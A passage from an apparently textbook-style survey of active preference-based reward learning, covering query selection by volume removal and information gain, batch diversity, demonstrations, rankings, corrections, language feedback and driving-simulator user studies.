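Sadigh and colleagues search over the car's controls, so every query shows two trajectories the car could actually drive. If the learner instead chose the feature difference that would make the best cut, there might be no way to drive a car that produces it. In their driving simulator, a trajectory is five steering commands and five acceleration commands, so a pair is described by 20 numbers, plus the starting state and the movements of the other car. The program simulates both drives, measures their features, calculates the score, and adjusts the numbers to raise it.

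In her dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), Sadigh tested whether this synthesis was necessary. Learning was faster with synthesis than with active selection from a fixed set of drives. But synthesis lost its advantage when the algorithms could pick any feature difference without having to produce a drive. A fixed list covers a space of a few features well, and searching it can't get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score but a better query exists elsewhere.

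All these rules are greedy, meaning that they pick the best next query without planning the ones after it. For volume removal, Sadigh and colleagues proved that a greedy learner removes at least $1-\varepsilon$ times as much volume as the best possible strategy if it asks $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ times as many questions. It therefore needs at most about three times as many questions to remove 95% as much volume. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a question removes less volume when the learner already has more answers. It ignores errors from the sampler and the search, and it assumes that people answer as the choice model predicts. The guarantee also covers only the volume removed, and a learner can remove volume without learning anything.

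### Why two identical trajectories get the highest score

In 2019 Bıyık and colleagues proved that, under the standard choice model, no query removes more volume than two copies of the same trajectory. The argument is short. Let $\bar P(A)$ be the probability of the answer $A$, averaged over all candidates. This is also the learner's own prediction. If the person answers $A$, the learner removes a volume of $1-\bar P(A)$, and the same holds for $B$. The expected volume removed is therefore

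$$\bar P(A)\big(1-\bar P(A)\big) + \bar P(B)\big(1-\bar P(B)\big) = 1 - \bar P(A)^2 - \bar P(B)^2.$$

The two averages add up to one, so this expression reaches its maximum of 0.5 when both are one half. Two identical trajectories always reach this maximum, because every candidate gives each answer a probability of one half. Judging a query by its worse answer, as in the 2018 formula, leads to the same result.

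The score depends only on the learner's average prediction, so it can't distinguish between two kinds of 50:50 question. In one, half the candidates would firmly choose $A$ and half would firmly choose $B$, which makes an excellent question. In the other, every candidate is indifferent. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal leads it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. This would be an ideal question for someone who never made mistakes, since it splits the range in half, but a real person can't see the difference between the two speeds.

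Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the score's many local optima. The search usually stops at one before it reaches a pair of identical trajectories, and the query there is often informative. Letting people answer "about equal" also prevents an identical pair from scoring highest.

The failure comes from combining volume removal with the standard choice model. To speed up their sampler, Bıyık and Sadigh replaced the standard formula with a simpler one, $\min(1, e^{w\cdot\psi})$ for the answer $A$, which never lowers the probability of a candidate that agrees with the answer. If the learner also uses this formula to score queries, a pair of identical trajectories removes no volume, while the example query with the three passengers removes at least 0.23.

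### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty about the weights. Uncertainty here means entropy. For a question with two answers, one of which has probability $p$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is one bit when $p$ is one half and zero when the answer is certain. The information gain of a query is the difference between two entropies:

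$$I = H\big(\bar P(A)\big) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H\big(P(A\mid w)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about how the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the person's weights, because people don't always answer consistently. A good query is therefore one that the person can answer confidently but whose answer the learner can't predict.

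In the example query, the three passengers choose $A$ with probabilities 0.77, 0.45 and 0.17. The average is 0.46, so the first term is just under 1 bit. The entropies for the individual passengers are 0.78, 0.99 and 0.65 bits, which average 0.81. The information gain is the difference, about 0.19 bits.

| Query | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical overtakes | 0.500 | 0 |
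| $A$ is 0.6 units faster, gap 0.8 units smaller | 0.497 | 0.19 |
| Same trade-off, differences three times as large | 0.494 | 0.60 |

Volume removal ranks these three queries in exactly the wrong order. Tripling the differences makes each passenger much surer of the answer, which triples the information but slightly lowers the volume removed.

Information gain uses the same probabilities as volume removal, so it takes about as much computation. Greedy selection also has a similar guarantee, in terms of information, if the learner chooses from a finite set of queries and the sampler makes no errors.

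Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in the same four simulated tasks used to test the "about equal" answer, including driving and tossing an object into a basket. Learning was faster with information gain in all four. The simulated teachers also made fewer mistakes on its queries than on the other rule's, especially early on, and slightly fewer than on random queries. The setup favours information gain, because the teachers answered according to the same choice model that the learner used to judge which questions were easy.

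### Whether people find the questions easier

The experiments with people therefore matter more. Bıyık and colleagues recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a task with a Fetch robot, which has one arm on a wheeled base. Participants first ranked the features, described in plain language, so that they would answer more consistently. In each task they then answered 15 queries from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. After each query they rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

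People found the information-gain queries significantly easier in all three tasks. Volume removal also produced several pairs that people couldn't tell apart, significantly more than information gain did in driving and tossing. At the end of these two tasks, participants watched the best trajectory under each learned reward and significantly preferred the one from information gain. The Fetch task had no final comparison because computing the best motion for the arm would have taken too long.

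The final comparison is the most convincing of these results because people judged the behaviour itself, not the questions. It shows that information gain is better than volume removal, but the study had no random queries, so we can't tell how much either improves on choosing queries at random. People also ranked the features beforehand, which may have led them to judge by those features and so fit the weighted-sum model better than they otherwise would have.

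Choosing questions by information gain avoids hard ones only if the choice model predicts that they are hard. A person may struggle to choose even when one trajectory has a much higher reward, for example if a clip shows too little to judge. *SENIOR* (2025) points out that rules based on the learner's uncertainty often pick segments in which the robot hardly moves, and people may label these wrongly. Its learner draws pairs of segments at random and keeps the pairs with the most movement for people to compare.

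*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) models which features a person attends to when comparing trajectories. The standard model assumes people consider every feature in every comparison. The paper adds a separate consistency parameter for each feature in each query, which sets how strongly that feature affects the answer. A value of zero means the person ignores the feature. Before each query, the robot sets these values according to what it expects the person to attend to, then picks the query with the largest information gain. This could help when trajectories differ in many ways, but the robot may be wrong about what the person notices. If a car assumes the passenger is watching only the gap, and the passenger actually chooses by speed, the car will attribute the choice to the gap.

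### When to stop asking

Each question also takes up the person's time. Bıyık and colleagues give every query $Q$ a cost $c(Q)$, measured in bits like the information, and have the learner continue only while

$$\max_Q\,\big[I(Q) - c(Q)\big] \ge 0.$$

Suppose the learner asks a question only if its expected information gain is more than 0.1 bits. It would ask the example query, which has an expected gain of 0.19 bits, but would stop if the best remaining query had an expected gain of only 0.05 bits.

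Bıyık and colleagues prove that, on average, a learner doesn't benefit from asking a poor question to set up better ones later. Because of diminishing returns, the expected value of a series of further questions can't exceed the value of the best current question multiplied by the number of questions. If that best question isn't worth asking, no fixed number of further questions is either. The proof doesn't cover a learner that asks one more question and continues only if the answer is surprising. Such a learner could sometimes do better, because a surprising answer can raise its uncertainty and make the next questions more valuable.

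The cost can also reflect how hard a question is to interpret. In one experiment, Bıyık and colleagues assigned a lower cost to questions whose two trajectories differed far more in one feature than in any other, such as two overtakes with nearly the same speed but very different gaps. The stopping rule stopped close to the best point in every task, both with this cost and with a flat cost per question.

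The researchers first used 100 simulated people to set a baseline for how many bits of information a question must be expected to provide to be worth asking. For each person, they found the baseline at which the learner would have stopped just as its estimate settled, and they used the average for 100 new simulated people. They could tell when an estimate had settled because they knew the true weights. For real passengers, a designer would have to decide how many bits a minute of their attention is worth, and the theory doesn't help with that decision.

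### Waiting time and batches

Synthesising a query can keep a person waiting. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) reports an average of 36 seconds for each driving query and 146 seconds for each query about a simulated swimming robot. It also reports that participants in Palan and colleagues' study had complained about the speed. If the passenger takes five seconds to answer each driving query, they spend most of the session waiting.

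Before each query, the learner runs the sampler to update its beliefs and searches the space of possible trajectories for the best pair. Both steps are slow, and a batch method does them once for ten queries. The 2018 version reduced the average time per query for driving from 79 seconds to between five and six. Biyik and colleagues later generated 500,000 random pairs in advance and had the learner choose ten at a time from this set, which reduced the average to about three seconds in every task.

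The one-at-a-time method synthesised its queries, while the batch method picked them from a ready-made set, so the timings don't show how much of the gain came from batching alone. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a one-at-a-time method using the same set would still be slow, because it would have to run the sampler and score the queries again after every answer.

Batches have other advantages. Several people with similar preferences can answer parts of a batch at the same time. If the reward is a Gaussian process, which takes a long time to fit, the learner refits it only once per batch. But the learner can't use earlier answers in a batch to choose later queries, so it usually needs more answers in total. The guarantee for greedy volume removal also becomes much weaker. Bıyık and Sadigh could prove it for batches only by assuming that just one query in each batch removes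 any volume, which multiplies the maximum number of questions by the batch size.

### Making a batch diverse

Choosing the ten queries with the highest information gain produces a poor batch. Queries with nearly the same feature difference have nearly the same score, so the top ten may be almost identical. Once the passenger has answered the first, most of the other answers are predictable.

The best batch would maximise the information in all ten answers together. Finding it exactly is infeasible, because even the 200 most informative of the 500,000 pairs can form about $2\times 10^{16}$ different batches of ten. Bıyık and Sadigh's most successful shortcut, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar queries and drops the less informative one until ten are left.

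The 2024 study improved on this with a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours sets of dissimilar items. Each query $i$ has a score $q_i$, its information gain. Two queries have a similarity $S_{ij}$ that depends on the distance between their feature differences:

$$S_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \psi_i - \psi_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This is 1 for two queries with the same feature difference and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\sigma$. The learner puts the products $q_i S_{ij} q_j$ into a table, or matrix, with one row and one column per query. In the simplest version, the probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the part of the matrix that belongs to its queries. For a batch of two, the determinant is

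$$q_i^2\, q_j^2\,\big(1 - S_{ij}^2\big).$$

The first two factors are larger when the queries are more informative, and the last is smaller when they are more similar. Suppose two queries each offer 0.19 bits and have a similarity of 0.95. Their determinant is about 0.00013. Replacing one of them with a query that offers only 0.15 bits but has a similarity of 0.3 to the other raises the determinant to about 0.00074. The second batch is almost six times as probable, even though one of its queries is less informative.

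The learner looks for the most probable batch under this distribution instead of drawing one at random. An exact search is again too slow, so it starts with an empty batch and keeps adding whichever query makes the determinant largest. Swapping the two trajectories in a query reverses the sign of $\psi$, so the similarity formula can rate the original and swapped queries as very different even though they are the same question.

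Biyik and colleagues tested the batch methods on 100 random reward functions in each of five tasks, with simulated teachers who made no mistakes. The determinantal method learned fastest in four tasks, and successive elimination was fastest in the fifth, which was to land a spacecraft. Simply taking the most informative queries came last overall.

Batches also did better than one-at-a-time synthesis for the same number of answers in the landing task and in tossing an object into a basket, where the search for the best pair of trajectories tended to get stuck at poor solutions. Measured by time, batches did better in every task where both methods could be run. These results weaken the case that Sadigh's dissertation makes for synthesis. A large enough set of random drives seems to cover a handful of features well, so synthesis is most useful when random behaviour rarely produces the differences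 that matter.

*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) also combines uncertainty and diversity to pick batches of comparisons, but for model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again.

These methods are practical partly because they have only a few weights for a sampler to track. A neural network has too many parameters for this, so researchers often measure uncertainty by training several networks and checking where their predictions differ. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) instead estimates uncertainty in a small part of the parameter space. It compares active with random selection on 12 standard robot-learning tasks and includes a test using real people's comparisons.

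### How much of the reward the robot needs to know

Information gain treats every bit about the weights as equally valuable, but some bits make no difference to what the robot does. Suppose the car can overtake in only two ways, and one is a unit faster with a gap 0.2 units smaller. The faster overtake would score 2 points higher for the passenger who cares only about speed, 0.8 higher for the one who cares equally about both features, and 0.4 lower for the one who cares only about the gap. The car should choose the faster overtake for both of the first two, so a question that only distinguishes between them wastes the passenger's time.

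*APRIL* already accounted for this by giving a trajectory a high score only if it might beat the best one so far. Maximum regret is a more cautious alternative. The learner looks for the two plausible rewards for which acting on one would lose the most if the other were true, and shows the person the best trajectory for each. In this example, the largest loss is 2 points, from choosing the slower overtake for the passenger who cares only about speed. Choosing the faster one for the passenger who cares only about the gap loses 0.4. The designer has to fix the scale of the rewards to compare such losses, and an arbitrary scale makes the ranking of the mistakes arbitrary too.

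Posterior sampling draws two rewards at random from the learner's current posterior and shows the best trajectory for each, much as Wilson and colleagues' disagreement rule draws two policies. It needs no calculation of losses. Early on, the two trajectories are likely to differ widely. As the posterior narrows, they become more alike and closer to what the person wants, so the person sees the behaviour improve during the session. This needn't happen with information gain, because, as Biyik and colleagues note, a learner can find the true reward by comparing only poor trajectories, provided that their features vary enough. However, the later questions in posterior sampling become harder to answer, because they compare two good and similar trajectories.

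An acquisition function is a formula for scoring possible queries. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues let the designer define when two rewards count as equivalent, for instance when they rank all behaviours in the same order. The learner then seeks only information that distinguishes non-equivalent rewards. Seeking information about the exact weights is the special case in which no two different sets of weights are equivalent.

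How much the robot should learn depends on where it will use the reward. A car that always drives the same road can stop learning once it has found the best behaviour there. On a new road, differences in preferences that didn't affect the best behaviour before may start to matter. For example, if the new road allows an overtake that is slightly faster than the others but leaves a much smaller gap, a passenger who cares only about speed and one who cares equally about speed and the gap will prefer different overtakes.

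The scene also limits what a query can reveal. If the shortest delivery route on a map is also the safest, no pair of sensible routes shows how much extra distance a person would accept for safety. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) therefore has the learner generate new scenes as well as new trajectories. Within a scene, its method, CRED, draws several rewards from the learner's current beliefs and computes the best route for each. The routes differ because the rewards differ, so comparing two routes tests which reward better fits the person's preferences. In the full cycle, described in *CRED* (2026), the robot selects a scene, generates two trajectories in it, asks for a comparison and updates its beliefs.

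Sadigh and colleagues had already let the starting state and the other car's movements vary from query to query. CRED extends this choice of scene to the layout of the environment, such as the type of ground along a path. Tung and colleagues tested CRED on simple grids and on real street maps from OpenStreetMap. They found that it improved the learned rewards, which also worked well in environments the learner had not used in its queries.

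## Adding demonstrations, rankings and spoken reasons to the comparisons

A person comparing two trajectories usually notices more than their choice can record, however carefully the learner picks the pair. A passenger who says "the second one, because the first came too close" gives both a preference and the feature behind it, but a learner that records only the preference loses that feature. Designers have tried several ways of collecting this extra information. Most require more from the person, and each needs its own formula for how people produce such answers.

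### Starting from a demonstration

In DemPref, the method of Palan and colleagues, the person first steers the robot through the task. The learner assumes that people aim for a high reward but don't quite achieve the best one. It multiplies its belief in each candidate $w$ by

$$e^{\beta_D\, w \cdot \phi(\xi_D)},$$

where $\xi_D$ is the demonstrated trajectory and $\beta_D$ sets how far to trust the demonstrator. Comparisons then update these beliefs in the usual way.

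Suppose the passenger takes the wheel and overtakes half a unit slower than average, with a gap one unit wider than average. The car initially gives the speed-only, balanced and gap-only passengers a probability of one third each. The demonstration changes these to 0.24, 0.32 and 0.44 if $\beta_D = 0.2$, and to about 0.04, 0.18 and 0.79 if $\beta_D = 1$. A designer who trusts demonstrations too much can therefore leave the car strongly favoring one candidate before it asks any questions. The formula is also only approximate, because it doesn't divide by a total over every trajectory the person could have driven, and this total differs between candidates. Without that division, a wide gap counts as evidence of caution even on a road where nobody could have passed closely.

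In simulation, one demonstration and ten comparisons brought the learner as close to the true weights as comparisons alone did after 30 in a driving task, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in reaching with a robot arm. Three demonstrations were not reliably better than one. In the reaching task, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, the extra two slowed learning. Repeating the passenger's overtake three times, for example, would raise the learner's belief that the passenger cares only about the gap from 0.44 to 0.64, even if the wide gap came from clumsy steering.

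Palan and colleagues also had 15 people train a real Fetch arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person trained it twice, once using DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, and once using inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations. Participants significantly preferred DemPref, for the robot's performance and as a system to use again. The robot trained on demonstrations alone often didn't try to reach the goal, because its learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. But participants didn't find DemPref any easier to use, and each query took about 45 seconds to generate. Since nobody trained the robot with comparisons alone, the evidence that a demonstration reduces the number of comparisons needed comes only from the simulations.

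### Why the demonstration usually comes first

*Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) calls what the robot learns from demonstrations "informative but imprecise". One demonstration gives information about every feature at once, but it reflects the person's mistakes at the controls as well as their wishes. A comparison can isolate one trade-off, and it is most useful when the robot already has a rough estimate of which trade-offs are in doubt.

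They also give a proof that this order yields at least as much information as the reverse. In their argument, a demonstration contributes the same amount of information whenever it arrives, because the robot doesn't choose what the person demonstrates. But the robot can choose better questions after seeing the demonstration. This argument is sound for a single question but less secure for a series, because picking the best next question each time doesn't guarantee the best series.

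In simulations of four tasks, with 100 runs each, learners that started with the demonstration did slightly but consistently better than learners that added it after the comparisons. Leaving the demonstration out hurt performance much more than adding it late, especially when the learner had asked few questions. But the simulated demonstration was the best trajectory in a large ready-made set, so these runs don't show how much a real person's clumsy attempt would help.

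### Choosing among several trajectories, or ranking them

A person can also look at more than two trajectories at a time. The most an answer can carry is the logarithm, to base two, of the number of possible answers:

| Trajectories shown | Picking the best (bits) | Ranking them all (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

DemPref treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best trajectory from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. The learner multiplies the probabilities of these choices to get the probability of the whole ranking. This is the Plackett-Luce model. If three trajectories have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the person ranks the best one first with a probability of 0.67 and then puts the other two in the right order with a probability of 0.73, so the whole ranking is correct 49% of the time.

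Palan and colleagues compared full rankings with best-of-many choices in simulated driving and spacecraft landing. The system learned significantly more from rankings than from the same number of best-of-many choices, and ranking three trajectories worked as well as picking the best of five. Since the person has to watch every trajectory, ranking three saves them two clips per query.

In a variant of DemPref, the person ranks the demonstration alongside two new trajectories. The top-ranked trajectory then takes the demonstration's place in the next query, so every query includes at least one reasonable trajectory. When the initial demonstration was poor, ten of these queries taught the learner as much as about 20 ordinary ones in the landing task and more than 25 in driving. The advantage was smaller when the demonstration was good. Some of the gain may come from ranking three trajectories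 instead of comparing two. These results come from simulated teachers, since the 15 people who trained the Fetch arm used neither rankings nor this variant. Bıyık's thesis adds scaled comparisons, in which people also indicate how strongly they prefer one trajectory.

### Correcting what the robot proposes

In coactive learning, the person slightly improves the robot's proposal. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) applied this to robot arms at a grocery checkout. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) extended it to household chores. Users could tap a better trajectory in a ranked list on a touchscreen, or correct a single point on the arm's path. They made this correction on a Baxter robot by moving the arm by its wrist. The PR2 robot's hardware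 didn't allow that, so they dragged the point on a screen.

A tap on the list is an ordinary comparison. Moving a point is more informative, because the person supplies a trajectory that the robot may never have come up with. The learner handles both in the same way, by adding the change in features to its weights:

$$w \leftarrow w + \phi(\text{corrected}) - \phi(\text{proposed}).$$

Suppose the arm carries a knife past someone, and the user moves a point so that the knife passes 0.2 metres farther away. The weight on distance rises by 0.2. If the detour also makes the motion a second longer, the weight on duration rises by 1, as though the user wanted a slower robot. Later corrections can reverse this mistake, but the robot can't tell from a single correction which of the changes the user intended.

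Jain and colleagues prove that a robot can learn from corrections that only slightly improve its proposals. Suppose that on average each correction closes a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap in reward between the proposal and the best possible trajectory. After $T$ corrections, the robot's average shortfall in reward is then at most proportional to $1/(\alpha\sqrt{T})$. A user who closes only a tenth of the gap each time needs up to a hundred times as many corrections as a perfect user for the same guarantee. If users consistently close less than the fraction $\alpha$, the guarantee includes an extra error that more corrections don't remove.

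The team tested the method on 35 household tasks and 16 checkout tasks, using experts' ratings of 3,400 trajectories to judge how well the robot ranked them. The method did better than a planner with hand-coded rules, such as keeping a glass of water upright. A robot that had practiced on similar tasks did better at first on new ones, although a robot without any practice caught up after enough feedback. In user tests, people could train the robots in a few minutes with a few corrections.

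### Asking which feature mattered

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, have the car ask a second question after each comparison: which feature was most responsible for the choice? In their model, the probability of naming feature $f$ is proportional to

$$e^{\beta_f\, w_f\, |\psi_f|},$$

so people tend to name a feature that matters to them and differs a lot between the two trajectories. The designer has to define the features so that more is better, since the formula makes people unlikely to name something they strongly dislike.

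The second question helps most when the first is too easy. Suppose one overtake is 0.6 units faster than the other and also leaves a gap 0.8 units wider. All three kinds of passenger will probably choose it, so the choice alone only moves the car's probabilities for the three kinds from one third each to 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35. If the passenger then names the gap as the reason, with $\beta_f = 1$, the probabilities become 0.14, 0.34 and 0.53. The car has learned about as much as it did from the first worked query, where the faster overtake left the smaller gap.

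In a driving simulator with seven features, ten people answered 20 ordinary comparisons and 20 that each added a question about the features. Then, in ten new scenes, they chose between the best trajectories under the two learned rewards. They picked the one from the reward learned with feature questions 74% of the time, though that method also collected twice as many answers from the same number of queries. The participants didn't seem to mind the extra work, rating the feature questions 5.8 out of 7 for usefulness.

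In an earlier pilot study, people answered the comparisons more consistently when they were also asked the feature question, with an estimated $\beta$ of 5.65 instead of 1.6. For two trajectories half a point apart in reward, this raises the chance of picking the better one from 69% to 94%. Having to give a reason may make people look more carefully. But the richer method also selects pairs that differ in only a few features, which are easier to compare anyway, and the pilot didn't separate the two explanations.

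### Feedback in ordinary language

Feature questions require a list of features that people can understand. People can rarely understand a neural network's internal features, so recent work lets them use their own words. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a person sees one trajectory and says what should change, such as "move farther from the stove".

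The system first learns what such sentences mean by training on pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the two differ. It learns to represent trajectories and sentences as lists of numbers, so that adding a sentence's numbers to a trajectory's gives the numbers of an imaginary trajectory with that change. The system can then treat the feedback as a comparison in which the person prefers the imaginary trajectory to the real one. It also infers that the person prefers the imaginary trajectory to those that other sentences would have produced, because the person could have complained about the speed but chose to mention the stove.

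Ten people tried this with a real WidowX arm that had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. They gave 20 answers with each method. On average, they rated the language method 23.9% higher than comparisons across the survey's attributes. They also spent 11.3% less time per query with language, including typing, since they had only one trajectory to watch. Nine were satisfied with the language method's time efficiency, and one with that of comparisons. But eight were satisfied with the convenience of comparisons, and only six with that of language. Both methods used random queries, so the study doesn't show whether language would beat well-chosen comparisons. The language method also requires the designer to prepare for each setting in advance. For this kitchen scene, the team collected 321 trajectories and 496 sentences, and the robot can only handle feedback about objects that appear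 in such data.

Language can also correct a learner that relies on the wrong feature. If the preferred box in every query is both large and red, a network can fit all the answers using colour alone, and will then choose a small red box over a large blue one. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, attach a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, splits the network's representation of a trajectory into a part that aligns with the reason and a part that doesn't. It then trains the first part to account for the choice and limits how much the second can contribute.

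Hwang and colleagues tested this in simulation by swapping the colours after training. In a task where the robot had to pick up the larger cube, a network trained on comparisons alone from two tasks judged 60% of the new pairs correctly. Adding reasons raised this to 82%. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, it was 78%, so a person wouldn't have to explain every choice. But a program supplied all the answers and reasons, and people may give vaguer or less accurate ones.

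### Comparing along several named qualities

In the newest robot experiments, reported in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) drop the overall comparison. They point out that it can be hard to say which of two attempts at serving toast is better if one robot uses its fingers instead of the spatula and the other drops the toast, so annotators compare the attempts separately on qualities such as hygiene, speed and smoothness. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, learns to score an attempt on any quality named in words. The policy learns which behaviour goes with which scores, and at test time an operator asks it for behaviour that goes with high scores.

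Torne and colleagues ran 20 attempts per method on each of four tasks with a real Franka arm. The table gives the success rates for their method, for a single overall comparison, and for imitating demonstrations together with the robot's own successful attempts:

| Task | Named qualities | Overall comparison | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Plate toast | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
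| Fold shorts | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The bowl task favours the new method, because an operator can ask for high scores on a particular bowl, whereas an overall score can't be used to specify a bowl. Without that task, the averages are 0.73, 0.39 and 0.40, still a large difference. The extra labels don't explain it either, because the overall-comparison learner had about as many labels in every task except folding shorts, where the team gave it more annotation time instead. In one simulated task, however, the new method led by only 0.84 to 0.79.

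Annotators produced each label about 1.85 times as fast as an overall comparison, because one viewing gave them several labels. At roughly five labels per pair, as in the toast task, labeling a pair would still take about 2.7 times as long as comparing it overall. Annotators had less freedom than the method's name suggests, since the researchers fixed the qualities in advance for three of the four real tasks. For the fourth, toast, annotators chose their own and came up with 41 different labels.

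Separate judgments, unlike an overall comparison, don't show how a person trades one quality off against another. If a passenger says that one overtake was faster and the other left more room, the car can't learn from this how many seconds a metre of clearance is worth. In Torne and colleagues' method, whoever sets the target scores has to make that trade-off.

### When the model of the answer is wrong

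There are more ways to misinterpret a richer answer than a plain choice. Jain and colleagues compared their method with one that treats every correction as the best possible trajectory. Users' corrections had only improved the robot's trajectory, so the second method accumulated contradictory examples and ranked trajectories much less accurately, even though it received the same kind of feedback.

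The right assumption can also change from task to task. One version of ReCouPLe requires the two trajectories to be equal in everything except the stated reason, and another only requires the reason to matter most. The strict version did better in the picking task when the cubes' size decided every choice (82% against 63%). The looser version did better in another simulated test, where the reasons varied and the background colour was the misleading cue (79% against 71% in one task and 90% against 76% in the other).

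Basu and colleagues assume that a person's choice and their stated reason are independent pieces of evidence once the weights are known. If the passenger in the first worked query also gives the gap as their reason, the model's probability that this is the gap-only passenger rises from 0.52 to 0.66. But if the passenger misjudged the gap, both answers would come from the same mistake, and the model would count it as two pieces of evidence.

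A more realistic model of the user can make learning worse. Basu and colleagues let simulated users answer "I don't know" to the feature question. In a test with one true reward function, the total probability that the learner assigned to weights close to the true ones was about 0.6 after 40 queries if users had to answer, and at least 0.8 if they could skip. The figure fell to 0.23 when the team added a model of when users were likely to skip, so that the learner could avoid such questions. They suspect that this model interacted badly with volume removal, the rule used to choose the queries.

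## Learning how people want a car to drive

Driving became the standard test for learning from comparisons partly because participants need no training. Most adults have a view on how close a car should get to another, while few have one on how a robot arm should reach for a cup. Researchers can also describe a short manoeuvre with a handful of features, so there are few weights to learn. And comparisons can cover situations that recorded driving almost never contains, such as the choice between two bad outcomes that Sadigh mentions in her dissertation.

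Demonstrations are also less useful for driving than they seem, because people may want a car to drive quite differently from the way they drive themselves.

### Do people want a car that drives like them?

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, studied this question with 15 students. Each drove for 15 to 20 minutes in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen. The 9.6-mile route included 14 tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car or turning left at a traffic light. The students returned on a later day as passengers, and the simulated car drove parts of the route in four styles: the passenger's own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers didn't tell the students that their own driving was among the four. They also changed the scenery, shuffled the tasks and smoothed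 out wobble caused by the simulator's oversensitive steering, because some people in a pilot study had recognised their own driving.

The passengers rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers scored each style's defensiveness by averaging measurements such as the distance to the car ahead, the braking distance before a junction and the speed in turns. The style that passengers liked best was significantly more defensive than their own. Nine of the 15 passengers preferred a style other than their own in at least one task.

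Most of them didn't realise this. In each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, and the defensiveness scores of their preferred and believed styles had a correlation of 0.86. But between 46% and 67% failed to pick out their own driving, and the correlation between their believed and actual styles was only 0.40.

The evidence that people generally want a more cautious car is weaker. The difference was significant in only two of the four test tasks. In another task, a lane change, several participants had left more room than even the defensive car did, and on average they preferred something more aggressive than their own driving. One of them remarked on how much room the car was leaving while watching what was actually a replay of their own drive. The significance test also treated about 60 choices from 15 people as independent, which overstates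 the strength of the result. The simulator didn't move, so participants couldn't feel the braking. The case against demonstrations holds even if some people don't want a gentler car, because it requires only that people's driving is a poor guide to what they like as passengers.

### The two-car simulator

Many experiments on learning driving rewards from comparisons use the same simple simulator. It shows a three-lane road from above, with two cars. One car follows a fixed path, and the person compares two paths for the other. Both options start from the same state, so any difference comes from the driving. People judge each manoeuvre by how it looks from above, without experiencing the ride.

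*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) defines the simulator's four features so that higher values are always better. In the paper's units, neighbouring lane centres are 0.17 apart and the car's maximum speed is 1. The learner evaluates the features at every time step and adds up the results.

| Feature | Value at one time step | Highest when |
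|---|---|---|
| Lane position | falls with the squared distance to the nearest lane centre | the car is in the centre of a lane |
| Speed | $-(v-1)^2$ | the car drives at maximum speed |
| Heading | $\sin\theta$ | the car points straight along the road ($\theta = 90°$) |
| Distance to the other car | $-e^{-(7\Delta x^2 + 3\Delta y^2)}$ | the cars are far apart |

Here $\Delta x$ is the distance between the cars across the road and $\Delta y$ the distance along it. The last feature is −1 when the cars are in the same place and approaches 0 as they separate. It is −0.82 when one car is exactly one lane to the side of the other, and −0.92 when it is the same distance behind. Sideways distance counts for more because cars are longer than they are wide.

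These formulas limit what a passenger can express. Katz and colleagues allow only weights of zero or more, so for every passenger the four features favour driving in the centre of a lane, at full speed, straight ahead and far from other traffic. A passenger who simply prefers to go slower cannot teach the car that. Passengers can differ only in which of these they would give up first when they can't have them all.

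### Why the learned rewards looked alike

Sadigh and colleagues found in simulation that their method also learned faster than one that asked random questions. They then tried it with people. According to Katz and colleagues, the participants' learned rewards were similar. The best trajectories under those rewards were safe but almost indistinguishable from one person to the next.

Biyik and colleagues got much the same result when they tested their batch method with people. Ten participants aged 18 to 53, none of whom had used the simulator before, each answered 150 driving queries in batches of ten. After about 70 answers, the car's best trajectory looked safe and sensible. The researchers judged this by watching the car in one scenario, so the figure is a rough guide to how long a session needs to be and doesn't show how well the reward would work on other roads.

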